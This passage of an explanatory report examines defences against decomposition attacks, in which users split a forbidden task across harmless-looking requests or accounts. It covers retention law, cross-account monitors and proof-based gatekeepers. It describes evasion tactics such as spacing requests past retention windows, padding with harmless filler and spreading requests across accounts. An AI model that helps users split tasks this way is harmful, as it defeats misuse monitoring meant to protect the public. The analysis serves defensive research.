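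Comparing requests from different customers is harder with either system. If A is in one customer's storage and B in another's, and neither request triggers an alert, someone would have to combine the two records to see the connection. Both companies say they want to detect misuse coordinated across accounts, but in their announcements they don't say whether this includes accounts at different customers or give any recall or false-positive rates.

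These arrangements are for businesses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, Private Safety Processing doesn't extend to consumer ChatGPT plans. Excluding consumers makes some sense for detection, since an attacker who needs several unconnected accounts can most easily open consumer ones. It also means that providers store the most data about consumers, who have the least power to negotiate.

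### What European data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which chat logs almost always contain. Three of its principles bear directly on a stateful defence:

- **Purpose limitation:** a company must collect data for stated purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with them.
- **Data minimisation:** it may process only the data those purposes require.
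- **Storage limitation:** it may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as those purposes require.

A student's request for A is hard to fit into these rules. Nothing about it is suspicious, and the provider's only safety reason to keep it is that the student might later ask for B and C. Nearly everyone whose request the provider keeps for this reason will never make those later requests.

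The company also needs a legal basis. The most likely one is legitimate interests, which requires a real interest, processing that is necessary to pursue it, and a balance that doesn't put the company's interest above the user's rights. The regulation's introductory text accepts network security and fraud prevention as legitimate interests. Stopping a customer from designing a weapon is a different aim, but a regulator is unlikely to consider it illegitimate.

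In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, said that using AI to improve cybersecurity could have legitimate interests as its legal basis if the processing was strictly necessary. The opinion covered the development and use of AI models in general and did not address how long a provider may keep chat logs to look for split tasks.

The research could affect the legal argument about necessity. In Azarafrooz's small test, a monitor with 50 selected entries caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than one with the full log. If larger tests confirmed this, a company would find it difficult to argue that its monitor needs the full log. It could still say that it needs the full text to select the entries or to investigate afterwards, but selecting entries justifies keeping the text only briefly.

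The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, religion, political opinions and some other subjects, and legitimate interests alone aren't enough to justify processing it. People discuss all of these subjects with chatbots. A provider can't remove such messages from a safety log without first scanning them.

For business customers, the provider usually acts as a processor, which handles data on the customer's instructions. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) lists "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" among the services OpenAI provides as a processor. That role fits monitoring that protects a customer from misuse of its own account, but it fits less well if OpenAI compares different customers' requests to protect the public, because a company that decides for itself why to process data generally takes on the fuller duties of a controller.

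Reusing conversations for training also tests purpose limitation. A version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to train its safety team's models on conversations flagged for review, even if the user hasn't agreed to training. Because the aim is still safety, this reuse may well be compatible with the original purpose. But deleting the conversation later won't remove what a classifier has already learned from it.

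The GDPR protects information about people, not trade secrets, and sets no fixed storage limit shorter than 30 days. Businesses sometimes overstate what the law forbids. Willing, for example, writes that storing proprietary data for 30 days violates the GDPR. Professional secrecy or contracts with clients may still prevent a law firm or hospital from accepting the storage.

### When courts and others want the record

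A company that keeps chats to find attackers may have to use them for other purposes. In 2025, the court hearing the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. The users weren't parties to the suit. OpenAI said zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

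A 30-day limit therefore protects users only as long as no court orders otherwise. Someone who asked a chatbot about a divorce and then deleted the conversation could not have foreseen that a newspaper's lawsuit would keep it from being erased. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their systems, neither had addressed whether a court could obtain logs that an AI company's software has written to a customer's own servers.

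The law also requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the authorities, so it keeps flagged images for a person to check even when the customer has zero retention. This exception is narrow because a single image can be enough to justify a report. A similar exception for split tasks would have to cover a great deal of ordinary text, because no single request in a well-split task would justify a report.

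Stored chats also attract thieves. Encrypting them with keys the customer controls protects against someone who breaks into the provider's storage, but not against someone who takes over the monitoring software while it has access to the decrypted text.

### Shorter windows

The simplest way to store less is to delete sooner. If records are deleted after 30 days, an attacker can keep the full set of parts from being on record together by leaving more than 30 days between the first request and the last. To keep even two parts from being on record together, the attacker has to leave more than 30 days between consecutive requests, so a three-part task takes just over 60 days. That delay would deter someone who wants quick money more than someone with a long weapons project.

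Keeping a fixed number of recent requests, rather than a fixed number of days, works badly. In Brown and colleagues' test, a monitor that read only a user's latest prompts did well when about half of the attacker's prompts were harmful, but it failed when the attacker added harmless filler.

Keeping less history can also reduce false alarms, since old, ambiguous conversations caused some in the cross-account monitor. But neither Brown's team nor Anthropic has published a comparison of recall with, say, 7, 30 and 90 days of history, so the choice of 30 days rests on judgement.

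The monitor also has to use the history the provider keeps. *TwinGate*'s memory holds only a few hours of heavy traffic, so thirty days of logs wouldn't help it block a request, though investigators could search them later.

### Studying groups instead of people

Anthropic built its Clio system to show how people use Claude without staff reading individual conversations. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The system embeds the summaries and groups similar ones, and a model describes each group. The system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, since a description of three people's chats could identify them.

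That last step removes the pattern that a small split task produces. Three accounts that ask for A, B and C might form a group of three, which the system would discard, or be sorted into three separate large groups of ordinary users. Clio is better suited to large campaigns, such as the coordinated search-engine accounts that it exposed in 2024. To act on such a group, investigators must link it back to particular accounts, which removes some of the anonymity.

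Grouping conversations periodically is also too slow to block a request. Brown and colleagues' faster monitor has to keep excerpts of real conversations so that a model can judge them, which gives up the privacy that Clio's summaries provide. Anthropic hasn't published a measurement of how many split tasks Clio finds.

### Processing in sealed hardware

Both OpenAI and Anthropic say that software will examine conversations that their staff can't read. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that software the company wrote still has to unlock the text. Customers need some assurance that this software does only what the company promises.

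Sealed hardware, known as a trusted execution environment, is one way to provide this. It is a protected part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the operator of the machine can't normally look inside. A monitor could run in it like this:

1. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the monitoring program and signs it with a key built into the chip.
2. The customer's system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version the customer has approved.
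3. If they match, it releases the key to the stored conversations.
4. The program decrypts the conversations, looks for misuse and sends out only an alert, such as a category and a severity.

In principle this doesn't reduce detection, because the same monitor can read the same text. It could also help detect tasks split across companies, if several providers let one approved program read all their logs and report only the matches. The providers would still have to agree on what the program looks for and how to recognise the same user.

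A provider that receives only categories and severities can't examine the evidence, so it would have trouble telling a correct alert from a mistaken one and might not notice a missed attack at all. The people who exposed the weaknesses in Brown and colleagues' cross-account monitor, by contrast, could see its scores and clusters. Customers could help by sharing examples, though dishonest ones would not do so.

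The protection also depends on the program that the customer approves. Changing a few lines could make the same sealed monitor report union organising instead of weapons research. Someone therefore has to inspect every update, and most customers lack the skill to do so. Researchers with physical access to machines have also broken several of these hardware designs.

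## Proof-checked outputs: what a gatekeeper would and would not guarantee

The defences described so far estimate how suspicious a request or a history looks, so they all make mistakes. Several researchers want to replace these estimates with mathematical proofs. An AI system would have to prove that its output meets a written safety specification, and a simple program, the proof gate, would check the proof before releasing the output. A valid proof holds however clever the AI or the user is, but it covers only one output, and a decomposition attack uses several.

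### From proof-carrying code to a gatekeeper

In a 1998 thesis, George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets certain formal requirements. Whoever receives the software doesn't have to trust its author, because a small program can check the proof. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro want to apply the same idea to powerful AI.

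Finding a proof can mean searching an enormous number of possibilities, but checking a finished proof is easy. A checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python. An AI that nobody trusts can therefore search for the proof, as long as people write the specification and control the checker.

Tegmark and Omohundro would also build such checks into machines, so that a DNA synthesiser, a drone or a computer chip wouldn't act without a valid proof. They argue that this could eliminate misuse, because no user can persuade an AI system to do what it provably can't. That is true of anything the proof covers, but in a decomposition attack the AI might only answer ordinary questions, while the attacker does the harm somewhere else.

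Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, divide such designs into three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, including what its designers are unsure about.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier provides a guarantee, which anyone can check, that the AI or its output meets the specification according to the world model.

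Suppose an AI system controls the inlet valve of a water tank. The world model describes how the water level responds to the valve and how much rain may fall. The specification requires the chance of an overflow in the next hour to stay below one in a million. The AI proposes a valve setting with a proof, and the gate passes the setting to the valve only if the proof covers every amount of rain the model allows.

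In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) set out a research programme on this approach for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and called the safeguard a gatekeeper. AI systems would help experts write the world model and the specification, search for proofs, and train a controller whose behaviour is easy to verify. When the gatekeeper couldn't verify the controller's next action, a backup controller with stronger guarantees would take over.

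### What a proof about one output asserts

For an output y, the proof might establish this:

P(harm, if the system releases y in state s) ≤ ε, for every state s that the world model allows

The limit ε is the risk the specification allows, and it doesn't have to be zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works at ARIA, made this point in reply to a critic who thought advocates were mostly promising failure rates of 0%.

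The probability comes from the world model, so an error in the model can make a valid proof misleading. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this by bounding the chance that the model is wrong at each step. If that chance is at most δ, a plan that provably meets the specification for n steps in the model should meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. With δ at 0.1%, this minimum is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. They suggest approving a system for a limited time and shutting it down safely if it then fails a new verification.

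A gate also blocks safe outputs that lack a proof. This is how it avoids the limit that Rice's theorem sets on judging programs by what they do. Some harmless programs will stay blocked because nobody has found a proof, or because the world model is too vague to allow one.

### Two safe outputs can make an unsafe pair

A gate that checks outputs y₁, …, yₙ one at a time establishes that each meets the specification. This doesn't imply that nobody can combine them into something forbidden, which is the guarantee the provider needs to stop a split task.

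Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this for a simple model of AI agents. Each agent has a set of capabilities. Rules specify which capabilities together make another one available, and some capabilities are forbidden. The closure of a set is everything it can lead to, found by applying the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

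In the smallest example, the only rule is that anyone with both A and B can get C, the forbidden result.

| Capabilities held | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Yes |
| B | B | Yes |
| A and B | A, B and C | No |

Two agents that each pass a safety check can still be unsafe together. The proof is an example in which one agent has capability A, the other has capability B, and together they can reach a forbidden capability C. This can't happen if every rule for gaining a new capability requires only one existing capability, because one of the agents could then have reached alone anything they can reach together.

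Spera assumes that the defender knows all the rules and has a complete list of forbidden results. Spera also treats capabilities as permanent and all-or-nothing, which leaves out the partial knowledge that the leakage bounds of Glukhov and colleagues allow for.

The theorem adds little to the counterexample. Spera acknowledges that the example is deliberately minimal and that researchers in logic and computer security already knew of the effect. The paper mainly contributes a vocabulary for describing dangerous combinations of AI capabilities and some methods for finding them. Spera also found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tool-use tasks included a step that needed several earlier results together. Such dependencies are evidently common in ordinary work, though the figure doesn't show how often they make harm possible.

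Two of the paper's other theorems are wrong. One implies that adding a capability never helps more when an agent already has others. But in the example above, adding B to nothing gains only B, while adding B to A gains both B and C. The other implies that, unless P = NP, there is no fast way to test whether a dangerous combination is minimal, meaning that every part of it is necessary. But removing each part in turn and recomputing the closure is a fast test. Neither error affects the main example.

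A gate that checks each output separately can ensure that no group of users gets both parts of a forbidden combination from the service, if the specification forbids releasing one of those parts to anyone. Separate checks fail when the specification permits every part. Spera therefore goes too far in concluding that separate checks on components can't guarantee the safety of the whole system, however carefully people design the components.

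### What the experiments imply for a proof gate

None of the experiments on decomposition attacks tested a proof gate, so their success rates don't predict how often such a gate would fail. The safeguards in those experiments judged mostly by the text and could miss a piece that was harmful by itself. A gate with a good specification might catch such a piece, including any in DecompBench that did damage despite an innocent description.

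Sun and colleagues' work applies more directly, because the answers to their matched benign requests passed the same software tests as the answers to the attacker's requests. If the specification concerns what the code does, a gate that checks answers one at a time will usually release both answers or block both. Their argument about two worlds with identical logs also covers any rule that uses only the log, including one that checks proofs. Their lower limit on attack success covers the same rules if attackers and ordinary users behave as Sun and colleagues assume.

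It is harder to say how a gatekeeper would have affected the results of the biology tests by Brown and colleagues, because someone would first have to write a specification of which biology answers are safe to release.

### A ledger for each user

One repair is to make the specification depend on what the user has already received. Let L be the user's ledger and K everything that the gate assumes the user can get elsewhere. The gate releases y only with a proof that:

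closure(K ∪ L ∪ {y}) contains nothing forbidden

The gate then adds y to the ledger. If K alone leads to nothing forbidden and no release changes that, the user can't reach anything forbidden after any number of releases. Someone who has received either A or B can't get the other.

Spera proves a similar result for groups of agents. A group is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include a minimal dangerous combination. Spera suggests listing all such combinations in advance, but the list can be very long. If a forbidden result needs 20 parts and each part has two interchangeable versions, the list has more than a million entries. Computing the closure for each request avoids the list and takes time roughly proportional to the size of the rule book.

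The guarantee holds only if the ledger contains everything the user received, including files that an agent created on another system, and the gate recognises A in any wording. Ledger entries also must not expire, because the user may still have A long after the provider deletes the record.

The gate could also fail if a user requests A and B at the same moment, because two copies of it might each check one request against an empty ledger and approve it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the ARIA programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann describes a database that could help, because it would accept a new entry only with a proof that the entry satisfies the rules. But each AI agent in the plan works on its own copy, and the copies synchronise later. Although this suits agents searching for proofs, a release ledger that worked this way would show the conflict only after the user had both parts.

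The set K is especially hard to get right. If A is in a textbook, it belongs in K, and the gate must refuse B to everyone from the start. If the designers overlook the textbook, the proof remains valid, but a reader of the textbook can get B from the service and make C. The list of parts may also be incomplete. In one attack by Jones and colleagues, the weak model learned from solutions to harmless tasks that merely resembled the harmful one, so there may have been no identifiable part to record.

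The gate burdens users with a legitimate need for both A and B, and everyone whose requests the provider must keep. The proof also covers only one ledger, so it doesn't establish anything about what the same person received through another account. If several people share an account, the gate may refuse B to one person because another has A.

### Treating all users as one party

The provider does not need to identify users if it keeps a single ledger of everything it has released to anyone. The answers any group of users has received are a subset of that ledger. Since every subset of a safe set is also safe, no group can reach C by combining its members' answers with K.

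For a fixed list of parts, the provider only has to record which ones it has ever released, without names or conversations, so it needs less personal information than it would to keep a ledger for each user. It still has to recognise the parts correctly, and if it refuses to release B, the requester can infer that someone has already received A.

The protection also blocks some ordinary users who ask later. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, a perfect global ledger blocked 22% to 26% of matched benign requests. Over a longer period the restriction becomes permanent, because once anyone has received A, nobody can receive B. Someone could request A just to prevent others from getting B.

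A provider could get the same guarantee without a ledger by refusing everyone, from the beginning, the part that ordinary users need least.

The guarantee also covers only the combinations that are on the list when the provider releases the parts. If researchers later discover that A and D together lead to another forbidden result, and the service has already released both, the gate can refuse further copies but can't recall the ones people have. The proof doesn't cover parts that people get from other companies or from a model on their own computer, unless the designers included those parts in K.

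### Keeping outputs inside one system

The third repair is to restrict the gate to systems whose outputs can combine only inside the system. Suppose the water tank has a capacity of 100 litres. A specification that limits each command to 60 litres would allow two commands that together add 120 and overflow the tank. A better specification limits the current level plus the new water to 100 litres. If the tank already contains 60, the gate rejects any command to add more than 40.

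A sensor reads the tank's water level, which reflects all earlier commands, whether one person or ten sent them. A proof about each action can therefore protect against split tasks here, though it can't for answers that people take away.

Dalrymple's programme mainly targeted problems of this kind. Its suggested applications included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and allocating mobile-phone channels. Dalrymple wanted early applications in areas that scientists already understood in principle, where small differences in starting conditions wouldn't make the outcome unpredictable. The specifications were to focus on harm that might come from within the system.

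The guarantee holds only if the sensors are accurate, the world model allows for water from other sources, and the commands have no effect except through the valve. If the AI sends engineers a written explanation with each command, the proof about the water level doesn't cover that text, because the engineers can take it elsewhere and combine it with other information.

A narrow purpose isn't enough if the product leaves the system. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is an AI that screens genetic sequences and approves one only if the risk of harmful use is below a limit. A separate proof for each order doesn't cover what a customer might do by combining several products after delivery. To cover those combinations, the specification would again need a ledger or a stricter rule for everyone.

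The operator pays for the modelling and the sensors, and users give up open-ended answers. The gatekeeper also does not ensure that the operator's aims are good. Dalrymple acknowledged that the programme's planned machine-learning work would "substantially facilitate AI misuse" if it succeeded, and wanted strict controls on its release. A reliable way to make AI systems meet a specification would presumably also work for a harmful specification.

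### Including the attacker in the world model

Proponents can reply that a gate that ignores combinations has an inadequate world model. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification. If a user might combine A with B next week, that is one of the effects. They also allow specifications to include hyperproperties, which are conditions on several possible runs of a system considered together. Their framework can therefore express the condition that no group of users may obtain both A and B.

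This is a good answer to the claim that proof-based safety must be stateless. But the provider still has to decide what to assume in the model about accounts it can't link. If the provider assumes that any accounts might belong to the same person, the proof must in effect treat all users as one party. If the provider assumes that separate accounts belong to separate people, the gate can release A to one account and B to another, and the proof will be valid even if one person holds both.

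Assigning a probability to each possibility doesn't solve the problem if the risk limit applies to each output separately. Suppose one request for A in 1,000 comes from an attacker who will go on to make C, and the specification accepts a 1% chance that an output contributes to harm. Every release of A passes, because its risk is 0.1%. After a million releases, about 1,000 attackers have A. To limit the total to one expected attacker, the gate would have to stop releasing A after about 1,000 releases, nearly all of them to ordinary users.

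The choice of baseline also matters. In the revised ARIA plan, a specification may limit the probability of harm compared with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Suppose an attacker gets A twice, through two accounts. Withholding either copy alone wouldn't have prevented the attack, because the attacker would still have had the other. If the specification compared each release with withholding only that release, neither would count as causing the harm. Comparing everything the service released with releasing nothing avoids this mistake, but the gate then has to assess all the releases together.

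### Were the designs meant for chatbots?

Another reply is that critics apply the idea to a task it was never intended for. This largely holds for Dalrymple's original plan, which promised a demonstration in at least one narrow domain and didn't propose to prove that every chatbot answer is safe. It is a less convincing defence of Tegmark and Omohundro, who wrote about eliminating misuse of general AI systems, including ones that users reach through a company's API.

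ARIA's aims were also somewhat broader than industrial control. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the applications work was originally meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of offering AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA abandoned that plan because AI had advanced faster than it expected, which it says disproved its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". If people can get such AI without going through a gatekeeper, a gatekeeper on one service can limit only what they get from that service.

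In November 2025 the programme cancelled its machine-learning work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that many of the abilities this work was meant to develop would probably appear in ordinary AI models soon anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for it to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The May 2026 plan made cybersecurity the first application and said that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

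By late November 2026, the £59 million programme, which is due to end in late 2027, was supporting eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The projects will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, but they won't show whether a gatekeeper can stop people from combining answers.

### The difficulty of specifying harm

Even for a single answer, someone has to define harm precisely enough for a computer to check. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of chatbot advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. The researchers consider requiring that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but verifying this would need a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs.

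A measurable substitute for harm may work until an AI system or an attacker starts to exploit the difference between it and actual harm. For split tasks, a list of forbidden combinations is such a substitute. An attacker can look for a harmful combination that isn't on the list, and the gate will then release each part with a valid proof.

Critics doubt that the world models will be good enough. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that software would struggle to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that modelling biology for such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. AI may shorten that considerably, but a gate that released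 answers about biology today would have to rely on existing models.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also include uncertainty, for instance by describing a set of possible human behaviours without predicting which will occur. Including uncertainty makes the guarantee more trustworthy but harder to obtain. If the set includes a user combining A with B, the gate can't prove that releasing both is safe.

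Proponents can avoid many of these problems by restricting the approach to tasks that people can specify. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, treats the arguments by Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantial written or recorded criticisms. A commenter on the post asked what fraction of economically valuable work the approach could cover if it applied only to formally verifiable tasks. The answer also matters for misuse, because if most users still need an ordinary chatbot for everything else, attackers can use that chatbot too.

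### When knowledge leaves the system

A gate cannot control how an answer is used once a person has read it. Tegmark and Omohundro's best response is to put gates on the later steps as well. In their bioterrorism example, a group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. They would require a proof of safety from the design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones, as well as from the computers that run the AI.

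A gatekeeper on the machine that makes the final product could stop some split tasks even if every answer from the chatbot gets through. An attacker may have asked about A and B separately, but a machine that has to make C receives the complete design, so the check doesn't depend on tracing which accounts supplied the parts. The specification can also be much simpler than a general definition of harm. For example, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest synthesisers that provably can't make certain listed pathogens.

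But the attacker must have no way to make C without a gated machine. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want a global industry standard for hardware, which would be hard to establish and wouldn't remove the unprotected machines that people already own. Some harmful results, such as fraudulent messages and forged documents, also need no special machine, because a person can use them as soon as the text is finished.

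ARIA's current work suggests that proofs could also be applied to the system an attacker wants to break into. One commenter on the defence of the approach thought most of it was far from practical, but still considered improving software security worthwhile. Ammann points to an earlier programme by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which formally verified components withstood sustained test attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

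A proof about such a component can cover every sequence of inputs. If no sequence of messages can open a connection without valid credentials, an attacker gains nothing by dividing the attempt into harmless-looking steps, or by getting each step from a different AI account. But the proof doesn't help if the attacker has stolen a password, because the component then receives valid credentials. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used stolen passwords in this way.
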